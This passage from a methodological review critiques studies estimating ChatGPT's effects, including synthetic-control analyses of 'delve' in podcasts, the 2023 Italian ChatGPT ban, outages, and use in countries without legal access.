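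$\mu$ can't be observed, but a synthetic control is unlikely to follow a word's rises and falls through the whole pandemic unless its average $\mu$ is close to the word's own. Abadie and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, a well-fitting synthetic control has a bias close to zero if the period before the event is long relative to the size of the random noise. With only three noisy months and a hundred donors, some combination of donors would match the word by luck and would not predict its later use.

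A close fit before the release does not protect the estimate from an influence that appears only afterwards. For instance, podcasters talked far more about AI from 2023 on, and a word's response to the pandemic is a poor guide to how it would respond to that change in topic.

### Finding unscripted speech

The July 2026 version of Yakura and colleagues' study covers 824,634 podcast episodes. To exclude scripted episodes, Yakura and colleagues first required at least two speakers and four changes of speaker in the middle ten minutes. This removes monologues but not, for example, two presenters reading the news.

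For those, they trained a classifier on human judgements. Three research assistants, who did not know the purpose of the study, listened to three 30-second clips from each of 399 episodes. They rated how spontaneous each episode sounded by counting fillers, repetitions, corrections and hesitations, with about five per clip as the dividing line. Their ratings agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier then scored every episode from its audio, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent at the chosen cut-off.

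The screening is based only on a stretch from the middle of each episode, so it could miss a host who reads out an introduction written by ChatGPT and then holds a spontaneous conversation. Even a small share of such introductions could matter for a rare word. If 2 per cent of episodes contain *delve*, a rise of 44 per cent needs fewer than one extra episode in a hundred. Counting words only in the middle of each episode would be a useful check.

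A few prolific shows do not explain the result. In a somewhat larger set of 930,812 conversational episodes from 38,294 shows, the ten largest shows supplied only 1.4 per cent of episodes. Leaving out the ten shows that used *delve* most barely changed the word's rise.

### Measuring which words ChatGPT favours

To measure ChatGPT's preferences, Yakura and colleagues had several GPT models polish, improve or rephrase human texts, such as scientific abstracts, and compared the results with the originals. The GPT score measures how much more often a word appears in the edited text. If $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{GPT}}$ are the shares of original and edited texts that contain the word, the score for one model, prompt and set of texts is

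$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

A word that appears in 1 of every 1,000 originals and 50 of every 1,000 edited versions scores 3.96. *Delve* had the highest score of any word, above 4, in the version of the study that introduced this score. Nobody knows which models and prompts people used, so Yakura and colleagues averaged over many possible mixtures of them.

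The scores are based on written text and the outcomes on speech, and the scores don't use any information about how a word's use changed after 2022. This is an advantage over choosing words that became more common after ChatGPT's release, because that method also picks up words that rose for other reasons.

A count of *swift* in podcasts includes mentions of Taylor Swift, a programming language, a banking network and a telescope. Yakura and colleagues therefore used a language model to check the occurrences of each favoured word in context and remove those with the wrong meaning.

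### Building a synthetic *delve*

Yakura and colleagues chose donors for each word in three steps. They kept the half of the vocabulary with the most neutral GPT scores, removed the 20 words closest in meaning to the treated word, and from the rest took the 100 words whose usage over time before the release was most similar to the treated word's. The first two steps are meant to exclude words that the release affected.

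They then smoothed the monthly series, because weights fitted to the raw data would partly match random noise. They fitted the smoothing curve only to months before the release, so later data cannot influence the choice of donors or weights. Comparisons after the release use the raw monthly figures.

For science and technology podcasts, 11 of the 100 donors received a noticeable weight:

| Donor | Weight in synthetic *delve* |
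|---|---|
| *arc* | 23.6% |
| *dose* | 19.8% |
| *convey* | 16.1% |
| *trauma* | 12.1% |
| *Mars* | 10.7% |
| *anchor* | 5.7% |
| *Marine* | 3.9% |
| *prominent* | 3.6% |
| *cloning*, *representation* and *grid* together | 4.5% |

The words *arc* and *Mars* are in the mixture only because their combined path from late 2016 to November 2022 resembled that of *delve*. It is hard to say why they should share any cause with *delve*, whereas the states in a synthetic California at least have economies and tax rates that one can compare.

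*Dose* is the most worrying donor because people presumably said it more during the vaccination campaigns of 2021 and less afterwards. That decline would lower the synthetic control after the release and make *delve* look too high. But the analysis averages logarithms, which limits the bias. A fall of 20 per cent in *dose* would lower the synthetic control by only about 4 per cent, and *dose* would have had to fall by 84 per cent to produce a gap of 44 per cent by itself.

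The synthetic control followed the smoothed path of *delve* with a typical error of 0.0091 in base-10 logarithms, or about 2 per cent. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the smoothing removes most movements shorter than about two years. Six years of data then contain only a few bends, and a hundred donors offer many ways to match them. Against the raw monthly figures, the typical error was 13 per cent.

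### How far *delve* rose above its counterfactual

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing *delve* was on average 44 per cent above its counterfactual in months 13 to 18 after the release (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). The results are weaker in the other categories:

| Podcasts | Gap in months 13–18 | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
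| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% | 0.010 |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% | 0.059 |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% | 0.040 |
| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% | 0.663 |
| All episodes | +9% | −15% to +32% | 0.218 |

The order of the categories makes sense if ChatGPT is the cause, because people who talk about technology probably started using it earlier than people who talk about sport. But the interval for sports is wide enough to include an effect nearly as large as the one found in science and technology, so the sports result is weak evidence that ChatGPT had no effect there.

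The estimate for all episodes together is more troubling, because it is only 9 per cent and not significant. The combined series has its own synthetic control, so its estimate is not an average of the rows above it, but one would still expect it to fall somewhere in the middle of the category estimates, which average 25 per cent. Anyone who cites the 44 per cent should say that it describes one kind of podcast.

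The choice of months could also have inflated the figure, since use of *delve* later declined. The 18-month limit does not seem to have been chosen for that purpose, because Yakura and colleagues had already used it in the first version of the study in 2024, when their data ended in May of that year. Averaging only the last six of those months is easier to question, although it is reasonable to leave out a period in which few people had used ChatGPT for long.

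### Ranking *delve* among placebo words

The main uncertainty is whether the synthetic control would have kept tracking the frequency of *delve* without the release, and an ordinary standard error would not capture this. Abadie and colleagues proposed a placebo test, like the one outlined for Stack Overflow, in which each donor in turn is analysed as if it were the treated unit.

Some words are harder to match than others, and a badly matched word can show a large gap after the release simply because it had one before. Yakura and colleagues therefore ranked words by a ratio:

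$$R = \frac{\text{mean squared gap after the release}}{\text{mean squared gap before the release}}$$

For *delve*, $R$ was 4.18. The typical error before the release was 0.054, so the typical gap over the 18 months was $0.054 \times \sqrt{4.18} = 0.110$, or about 29 per cent.

A ratio can be large even when the effect is small. *Innovative* had a ratio of 4.87, higher than that of *delve*, but its synthetic control fitted so well that this corresponds to a typical gap of only 11 per cent.

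The p-value is the share of words, counting the treated word itself, with a ratio at least as high as that of the treated word:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of placebos with a ratio at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of placebos}}$$

*Delve* ranked first among 101 words, so $p = 1/101 = 0.010$. This is the lowest p-value possible with 100 placebo words, just as 0.20 is the lowest possible with five platforms. It means that no placebo word ranked above *delve*, but it doesn't measure how far *delve* stood out from them.

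The limit also matters because Yakura and colleagues examined five series (four categories and the total). A standard correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and five times 0.010 is 0.05. The result for science and technology podcasts is therefore only just significant after correction, and 100 placebos could not have produced a lower p-value.

The confidence intervals come from the same placebos, so their width reflects how far ordinary words drifted from their synthetic controls in the same months. In science and technology podcasts, this drift was often as much as 20 per cent in either direction.

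### The 36 highest-scoring words

*Delve* is the most famous example of ChatGPT's vocabulary, and a result for one famous word could be a fluke. Yakura and colleagues therefore built a synthetic control for each of 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts and looked at the 36 with the highest GPT scores, the top 1 per cent. They fitted a line with a possible bend at the release to each word's gap, in base-10 logarithms:

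$$\text{gap}_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{Pre}}\,t + \beta_{\text{Post}}\,\max(t - T_0,\,0) + \varepsilon_t$$

Time $t$ is in years, and $\beta_{\text{Post}}$ is the change in slope at the release. This change was positive for 28 of the 36 words. The 95 per cent interval was entirely above zero for 13 of those, but the other 15 increases in slope could be noise.

The average slope change for the 36 words was 0.030, which adds up to a rise of about 11 per cent over 18 months. Without *delve* it was 0.027, or about 10 per cent, so the typical effect on a favoured word is much smaller than the effect on *delve*.

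To see what chance would produce, Yakura and colleagues shuffled the GPT scores among the words 1,000 times. The average for a random 36 words rarely exceeded 0.013, and the real average was higher than the average in every shuffle. This comparison is better evidence than the count of credible rises, because many words with no connection to ChatGPT also changed credibly in those months.

Words that ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer. The average slope change among the 1 per cent of words with the lowest scores was −0.002, well within the range expected by chance. If podcasters were copying ChatGPT's style as a whole, one might expect these words to decline. The result fits better with people picking up particular words they keep encountering, since a missing word is much harder to notice.

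### Placebo launch dates

Yakura and colleagues also moved the assumed release date month by month. For each date, they compared the 24 months before it with the 18 months after it and calculated the average slope change for the same 36 words. The average was higher at the true date than at any of the 28 earlier dates whose window ended before ChatGPT came out. This gives a p-value of 1/29, or 0.034, again the lowest possible.

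This test is much weaker than it looks because the windows overlap heavily, as with the placebo dates for Reddit. Each window lasts 42 months, so two cannot fit into the six years before the release without overlapping.

The placebo tests at earlier dates have a more basic problem. The researchers refitted the line at each date, but they measured the gap from synthetic controls already fitted to the whole period before the release. The weights in those controls were chosen to make the gap small throughout that period, including the months used as placebos, so a large bend there would have been surprising.

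The same problem affects their check for earlier trends. Across all 3,535 words, the median size of $\beta_{\text{Pre}}$ was 0.001, against 0.015 for $\beta_{\text{Post}}$. Yakura and colleagues consider this a real test because the fitting restricts the level of the gap and not its slope. But a good fit restricts the slope too, because a gap that changed steadily would be large at one or both ends of the period. For a straight-line gap with slope $b$ over six years, the typical error is at least $\sqrt{3}\,b$. The error of 0.0091 for *delve* therefore limits the slope to at most 0.005 a year in the smoothed data, whatever the quality of the counterfactual.

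The median of 0.015 also covers thousands of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. So a typical word began to drift from its synthetic control at the release date only because the fitting stopped there. The ranking of *delve* against placebo words is still valid, because the placebos also went from fitted to unfitted months at that date.

A better test would be to fit the weights only on data up to an earlier date, such as November 2020, and see how well they predict the following 18 months. Abadie describes a similar split into training and validation periods, which researchers use to decide how much each characteristic should count in the match.

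### Changes to the method

Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis of *delve* with four variants of the method:

| Variant | What changed | p-value for *delve* |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | | 0.010 |
| C1 | Any word with a similar earlier path can be a donor | 0.050 |
| C2 | 10 donors instead of 100 | 0.091 |
| C3 | Weights depend only on how similar each donor's path is | 0.040 |
| C4 | Counts include all meanings of a word | 0.010 |

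The gap after the release appears in all of them. The 0.091 is again the lowest possible value, since *delve* came first among only 11 words. *Delve* no longer came first in C1, where four placebo words had a ratio at least as high, or in C3, where three did. The result is fairly stable, but the 0.010 depends partly on how the researchers chose donors and weights.

All five analyses use the same smoothing, which affects how good the earlier fit looks more than any other choice. A comparison on the raw series would have been more informative than C4, because *delve* has few other meanings to remove.

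The rule for choosing donors differs more between versions of the study than within the latest one. The first version, which covered 279,480 academic talks on YouTube, had no donors and compared each word with its own earlier trend. By that method, use of *delve* rose by 48 per cent in 18 months, *adept* by 51 per cent, *meticulous* by 40 per cent and *realm* by 35 per cent.

A later version introduced synthetic control. The researchers took the 10 per cent of words with the most neutral scores and chose the 100 closest in meaning to the treated word. They also tried 100 close synonyms regardless of score, and 100 random words. *Delve* still rose in the YouTube talks with either set.

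The July 2026 rule reverses this and excludes the words closest in meaning. A word with a similar meaning tends to come up in the same conversations, so it shares the effect of a change in topic. But speakers may also start using *delve* in its place, as they might with *explore*, which would make it a contaminated donor. Excluding such words reduces the risk of contamination but leaves donors like *Mars*, whose use depends on other topics and news. *Delve* rose under both rules, which is reassuring because their weaknesses are nearly opposite.

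### Academic talks

The July 2026 version repeats the analysis on academic talks from YouTube, where *delve* again came first among 101 words. *Comprehend*, *boast*, *swift* and *meticulous* also rose. Most of these talks are prepared, so the researchers skipped the screening for spontaneous speech. For the first version, they listened to talks containing *delve* and found that speakers used it both in free conversation and when reading aloud.

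*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also studied academic presentations. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) describes both sets of talks as scripted speech, with trends similar to those in scientific writing. Such talks show that audiences hear ChatGPT's words, but a scripted talk is no better evidence than written text that the speaker has adopted them.

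### What it means to treat words as units

The Proposition 99 study compared cigarette sales in California with sales in states such as Utah, so the treated and control groups were different people. In the podcasts, the same people say both the treated word *delve* and control words such as *convey*, often in the same conversation. The podcast analysis therefore has no unexposed group of speakers, and its controls are words that ChatGPT gave people less reason to use.

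If a different kind of person starts making podcasts, the treated and donor words still come from the same episodes. A comparison of two groups of speakers would have to assume that this change was the same in both groups.

The advantage is only partial, because a change in who speaks can affect some words more than others. ChatGPT favours formal words. Suppose that academics are 20 per cent of speakers and say each formal word twice as often as everyone else. If their share grows to 30 per cent, every formal word becomes 8 per cent more common even though nobody talks differently. That is not far from the average rise of 11 per cent for the 36 highest-scoring words, but much less than the 44 per cent rise for *delve*.

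Donor words that academics also favour would remove this false effect, and *arc*, *dose* and *cloning* may be such words. But Yakura and colleagues did not match donor words on formality. Placebo words as formal as *delve* that ChatGPT does not favour would be a stricter comparison than words with a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

The 36 words are also not independent evidence, because a guest who says *intricate* is probably more likely than most to say *meticulous*. One change in the guests can therefore raise the use of many of the words together. If each word were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the probability of at least 28 rising would be about 1 in 1,700, but this calculation doesn't account for words moving together. Shuffling the GPT scores doesn't either, because it breaks up groups of words that tend to do so.

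Adding more episodes would not solve these problems, any more than adding weeks of data would for Stack Overflow.

### A smaller collection with mixed results

Anderson and colleagues looked for the same change in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They compared episodes from before 2022 with episodes from 2023 to 2025, taking equal numbers from each podcast. Their 34 target words had all become much more common in writing after ChatGPT's release, and 20 of them occurred in the podcasts.

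Fourteen of the 20 rose and six fell. The changes for seven were significant, five upwards and two downwards:

| Word | Uses per million, before | Uses per million, after | Change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *surpass* | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% | Yes |
| *boast* | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% | Yes |
| *strategically* | 1.74 | 3.27 | +88% | Yes |
| *delve* | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% | No |
| *align* | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37% | Yes |
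| *significant* | 39.74 | 46.63 | +17% | Yes |
| *comprehend* | 3.66 | 3.79 | +3% | No |
| *realm* | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18% | Yes |
| *crucial* | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% | Yes |
| *groundbreaking* | 3.20 | 1.89 | −41% | No |

The rise in *delve* is almost the same size as in Yakura and colleagues' podcasts, but it is not significant. It is based on only about 30 uses before and 50 after, which is consistent with anything from a small fall to more than a doubling. The results for *realm* disagree more clearly, because it rose in the first analysis of YouTube talks but fell here. That analysis had no control group, and many of its speakers were reading prepared text, either of which could explain the disagreement.

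The weighted average change over all 20 words was 0.210 in logarithms, or about 23 per cent (p < 0.001). As a baseline, Anderson and colleagues used 87 synonyms, such as *explore* and *examine* for *delve*, whose average change was 0.033 and not significant. They tested the two averages separately, but the difference between them resembles a difference-in-differences estimate. That difference is 0.177, or 19 per cent, and their figures imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly 6 to 35 per cent.

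That interval is calculated as if each use of a word were a separate observation, although one guest may say *boast* several times in an hour. It also doesn't account for how much the change varies between words. Treating each of the 20 words as one observation gives a similar average rise but a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence for an overall rise is decent, but weaker than p < 0.001 suggests.

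Taking equal numbers of episodes from each podcast did not fully balance the comparison. The Lex Fridman podcast supplied 21 per cent of the words in the earlier period and 31 per cent in the later one. If its speakers use a word twice as often as those on the other podcasts, this shift alone raises the word's overall frequency by about 8 per cent. Measuring the change within each podcast, then averaging the changes, would avoid the problem.

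Topics also changed, because several of the podcasts discuss AI and there was much more to discuss about it from 2023. "Aligning" AI systems with human values became a common subject, as did whether machines will "surpass" people. At least two of the five significant rises could therefore come from what the speakers were discussing rather than from ChatGPT's influence on their word choice.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that spoken word choice has converged moderately and selectively with that of language models. They leave open whether AI caused the change or the language was already moving that way. Their caution is right, because their design has only one "before" period and they cannot tell whether a word was already rising. Yakura and colleagues can tell whether *delve* was, which makes their case for a causal effect stronger.

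### Transcription as a source of false trends

All these studies count words in transcripts, so they are open to the kind of error that probably produced the jump in *um* on YouTube. In logarithms, the measured frequency of word $w$ in month $t$ is

$$\ln(\text{measured}_{w,t}) = \ln(\text{spoken}_{w,t}) + c_w + c_t + c_{w,t}$$

Here $c_w$ is a constant error, such as always missing one use of *delve* in ten. Comparing the word with its own past removes it. Subtracting the control removes $c_t$, an error that changes over time but affects every word equally. But no control removes $c_{w,t}$, a change in how well the software recognises one word. If an old program recorded 80 per cent of all uses of *delve* and a new one records 96 per cent, *delve* appears to rise by 20 per cent.

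Yakura and colleagues used the same version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, throughout. It makes mistakes, but it makes the same kinds of mistakes with recordings from 2018 and 2024, so a false trend could come only from changes in the recordings. For instance, better microphones might make rare words easier to recognise, but this should also raise the measured frequency of placebo words about as rare as *delve*.

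Anderson and colleagues used podcasts' own transcripts where available and transcribed the rest with Whisper. Podcasts may have changed their transcription service between 2019 and 2025, but the synonyms barely changed on average, which is evidence against a large general shift in $c_t$.

They help less against errors specific to ChatGPT's favourite words. Some podcasts may now use a language model to tidy their transcripts. If that model replaces *look into* with *delve into*, the transcripts will show the rise that the researchers were looking for, even though the speakers never said *delve*. The original audio is public, so transcribing all 1,326 episodes with one fixed model would show whether this happened.

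## Comparing places and people with different access or use

The podcast studies compare words because nobody knows which speakers used ChatGPT. When a government or company cuts off a product in one country, or releases it there later than elsewhere, researchers can instead compare people who had access with people who did not, provided that the second group did not find another way to use it.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

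On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI stopped serving Italian internet addresses until 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that no press article had suggested beforehand that a ban was coming. The ban suits difference-in-differences well because its date is exact, the reason for it was unrelated to outcomes such as how much Italians were programming or trading, and similar countries kept their access.

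Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Their main outcome was whether a user published a release (a version of a program that others can install) on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, about half the average of 2.4 per cent. They found no effect over the next three working days.

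That estimate was uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 9 per cent fall to a 91 per cent fall. It was also the only significant effect of the ban among the 16 in the main table, which covered four outcomes, two groups of users and two periods. Even if the ban had changed nothing, about one test in 20 would give a significant result.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced this version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the controls and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. The outcome is whether a user did any productive work on GitHub that day, such as submitting code. The ban had no significant overall effect on this measure. But among users classed as less experienced because they opened their accounts in 2017 or later, activity rose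 by 8 to 9 per cent, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-values for activity were between 0.085 and 0.179, while the result for accepted changes remained highly significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty code from ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and found nearly the opposite. It covered the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. When Italian developers lost access, their code production fell by 6.4 per cent, with the largest effect among novices, and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, knowledge-sharing activities, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6 per cent.

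| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | About 8,000 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Control countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time covered after the ban began | Five working days | Four working days | Eight weeks |
| Main result | Half as many releases for two days | No overall change in activity | Code production down 6.4% |
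| Less experienced users | Not the main comparison | More active | Largest loss |

Noise alone does not easily explain the disagreement, because the 2024 estimate for all users has an interval from a fall of 4 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, which excludes a fall of 6.4 per cent. But the studies measure different things. A programmer who still works every day but finishes less would appear unaffected in a measure of daily activity and less productive in a count of contributions. Losing ChatGPT may also matter more in the third week than in the first, because a programming project takes longer than four days.

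Only one country lost access, however many users a study includes. As with Stack Overflow, more observations cannot remove the effect of another event that happened only in the treated unit. The ban also began a week before Easter, when work patterns change anyway. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis on the week before Good Friday in 2022 and found no comparable pattern, which is reassuring, although it covers only one other year.

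### Share prices and analysts' forecasts

Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices to estimate what investors thought the ban would cost. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 from the rest of the EU and the UK, by industry, size and profitability. Companies in information and professional services counted as exposed, because a chatbot can do many of the tasks in those industries. A return is already a change in price, so one subtraction compares industries and a second compares countries:

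$$(R_{\text{Italy, exposed}} - R_{\text{Italy, other}}) - (R_{\text{Europe, exposed}} - R_{\text{Europe, other}}) = -8.7\%$$

The second bracket was +4.7 per cent, so the first must have been about −4.0. More than half of the estimated effect therefore comes from exposed companies elsewhere in Europe doing well that month. That part is an effect of the ban only if exposed Italian companies would have done equally well without the ban. The ban had no detectable effect on the Italian market as a whole.

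The timing is also hard to explain by a loss of productivity. Investors usually react to a surprise quickly, but in a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed shares fell behind by 1.5 per cent in the first three days and by 5.5 per cent over the whole ban. The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors still feared further regulation. If so, the fall reflects expected rules for AI companies at least as much as the four weeks without ChatGPT.

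Their study of financial analysts is more convincing because it compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same company in the same month, so bad news about the company should affect both groups. The sample had 177 analysts, about a third of them based in Italy, who covered 112 Italian companies. During the ban, the likelihood of a forecast from the analysts in Italy fell by 10.9 per cent relative to those abroad. Some of this drop could come from national holidays, since Italians have 25 April off and the comparison months were January to March.

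The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds evidence that the ban changed what analysts did. Detectors found less AI-written text from analysts in Italy during the ban. The number of forecasts fell more among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-assisted, and a holiday would not obviously affect those analysts more than their colleagues. Forecasts also became less accurate.

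### Getting around the ban

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured interest in such workarounds with a variant of synthetic control that used other EU countries as donors. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a user's location and are hard to block, rose by about 9 per cent, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

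These figures show that people looked for a way round the ban, but they don't measure what share of ChatGPT's users found one. That share affects how to interpret every estimate above, because a group average dilutes the effect on the people who actually lost the tool.

An average effect can be implausibly large given how many people could have contributed to it. Suppose that 40 per cent of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT. If all of them lost access, a 6.4 per cent fall in average output means that they produced 16 per cent less on average. If half of them found a workaround, the other half must have produced 32 per cent less. If only 20 per cent had been users and half of those found a workaround, the remaining users must have produced 64 per cent less, which is hard to believe four months after the product came out.

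Developers also had substitutes, such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which kept working in Italy throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another, but according to Bertomeu and colleagues, Bard did not reach the EU until July. Staff at listed companies probably had fewer ways around the ban than independent programmers, because many employers forbid VPNs. This could explain why the ban seems to have affected analysts more clearly than coders.

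### Why losing a tool is not the reverse of gaining it

Someone who has used ChatGPT for four months and then loses it is not in the same position as someone who never had it. Write $Y(0)$ for a person's output without the product, $Y(1)$ for output with it, and $Y(1\!\to\!0)$ for output after having it and losing it. The two effects are

$$\text{introduction} = Y(1) - Y(0) \qquad\qquad \text{ban} = Y(1\!\to\!0) - Y(1)$$

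The effects of introducing and banning ChatGPT are equal and opposite only if $Y(1\!\to\!0) = Y(0)$. Suppose a programmer produces 100 units a week without ChatGPT and 110 with it. In the first week of a ban, output might drop to 95 because the programmer spends a day setting up a VPN. By the third week it might be 105, because the programmer remembers techniques learned from ChatGPT. The ban then seems to reduce output by 15 units in the first week and 5 in the third, while the introduction raised it by 10.

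Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the brief fall in releases came from time spent evading the ban on ChatGPT. People also knew that the ban might be temporary, so they could have postponed work that was easier with ChatGPT. That would exaggerate the loss during the ban and produce a false gain afterwards.

The difference is even larger for language. A ban could show how much text people had been producing with ChatGPT, since that use ends at once. It would show very little about the language they had absorbed from it, because a writer who has started to use *delve* will not stop within four weeks.

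### Outages

Technical failures make ChatGPT unavailable for hours rather than weeks, and they happen repeatedly. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume on American stock markets fell significantly during such outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article for the researchers' university, they used eight outages that occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours.

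A ChatGPT outage affects everyone, so the control must be the same stocks at other times. The eight outages fell on different days and at different hours, so a regular daily pattern is an unlikely explanation. Trading volume didn't fall until about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was also larger for companies with fresh news.

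The size of the effect is less certain. Chong gives a fall of roughly 10 per cent of average volume, but another article from the same university, SMU, gives roughly 6 per cent. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found that small private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent, and a placebo test showed no significant effect. All of these are large effects for a product less than a year old.

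Outages may not be random, since a service can fail because too many people are using it. If that happened on days of important news, trading would have been unusually heavy during the outages, and the estimates would be too small. A failure elsewhere on the internet would make them too large by stopping some people from trading at all. Cheng and colleagues searched the news for other services that had failed at the same times and found none.

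An outage is too short for people to change their habits or skills, so it is a good test of whether they were using the product at that moment but cannot be used to estimate the product's lasting effects.

### Use in countries without legal access

Many countries never had official access to ChatGPT, and several studies use them as controls. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, compared programming activity on GitHub in 120 countries with access and 27 without it. They used difference-in-differences, synthetic control, and synthetic difference-in-differences, which combines the first two. Like synthetic control, this last method weights the control countries, but their weighted average only has to run parallel to the treated countries, not match their level. It also gives more weight to the earlier quarters that best predict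 the later ones.

They found that ChatGPT's availability significantly increased the number of code uploads, projects and active developers per 100,000 people. But their data are quarterly and end in March 2023. They count the last quarter of 2022 as treated, so two of the six "after" months came before the release. Other differences between the control countries and the rest also changed at about the same time. Russia, for example, lost many programmers to emigration after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The comparison also works only if people in the 27 control countries used ChatGPT much less than people elsewhere.

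Restrictions on access apparently did not stop scientists from using ChatGPT. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated use from the abstracts of preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before publication. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22 per cent of preprints from China, where OpenAI did not allow access, and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access.

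False positives do not explain the gap. On biology and medicine abstracts from before the release, the classifier wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent from countries without access and 2.0 per cent from countries with it. On arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, the rates were 2.8 and 4.5 per cent respectively. Legal Chinese alternatives do not explain the gap either, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of August 2023. Before that, people in restricted countries could buy approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers.

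Bao and colleagues looked separately at the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot available, and found no significant gap. This is little evidence about whether the restrictions worked, because there was hardly any use to compare. In biology and medicine, the baseline rate of detected use in countries with access was 2.6 per cent, barely above the false-positive rate. Over the full period, which runs to March 2024, use was higher in countries without legal access, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv. Some of the later use may have involved Chinese models.

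Bao and colleagues conclude that geographical restrictions have been ineffective in science. The restrictions clearly did not keep use low. It is harder to tell whether they reduced it, because Chinese scientists may have had more reason than most to want help with English, and might have used ChatGPT even more with legal access. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in those with restrictions. This makes a large reduction less likely, but demand for help with English can vary widely within Asia too.

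### How use among the controls distorts the estimate

The effect on a difference-in-differences estimate follows directly from the shares of users. Let $u_T$ and $u_C$ be the shares of the treated and control groups that use the product after its release, and let $\tau$ be the effect on each user. If the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the treated group changes by an extra $\tau u_T$ and the control group by an extra $\tau u_C$, so

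$$\text{estimate} = \tau u_T - \tau u_C = \tau\,(u_T - u_C)$$

The true average effect on the treated group is $\tau u_T$. Dividing the estimate by it gives the fraction that the comparison recovers:

$$1 - \frac{u_C}{u_T}$$

| Use in treated group | Use in control group | Estimate as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 11% | 22% | −100% |

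The last row uses the August 2023 figures from Bao and colleagues, with China as the control. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that *delve* appears in 1 per cent of abstracts that authors write alone and 5 per cent of those that ChatGPT has edited. ChatGPT then adds 0.44 percentage points to the word's frequency in countries with legal access and 0.88 points in China. Subtracting China's increase from the other countries' gives −0.44 points, so a researcher who trusted the official list of countries would conclude that access to ChatGPT makes scientists use *delve* less.

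If researchers can measure use in both groups, they can divide the estimate by the difference in use. Here −0.44 divided by −0.11 gives the correct effect of 4 points per edited abstract. But this assumes that the product has the same effect on users in both groups, and it magnifies every other error. If the frequency of *delve* in the two groups had diverged by 0.2 points for unrelated reasons, dividing would turn that into an error of 1.8 points.

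The same calculation makes Quispe and Grijalba's result hard to interpret. If programmers in the 27 countries used ChatGPT as much as other programmers did, its effects would largely have cancelled out in the comparison, and the rise they found must have another cause. Programmers may have behaved differently from scientists. But being on OpenAI's list of unsupported places doesn't mean a country was untreated, and the same applies to the Russian and Chinese forums in the Stack Overflow study.

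### A staged release on a petition website

A company can create a much cleaner comparison by releasing a feature in stages. In 2023 Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions, added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. After a trial from April to September, everyone in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got the tool in early October, and Australians got it in late December.

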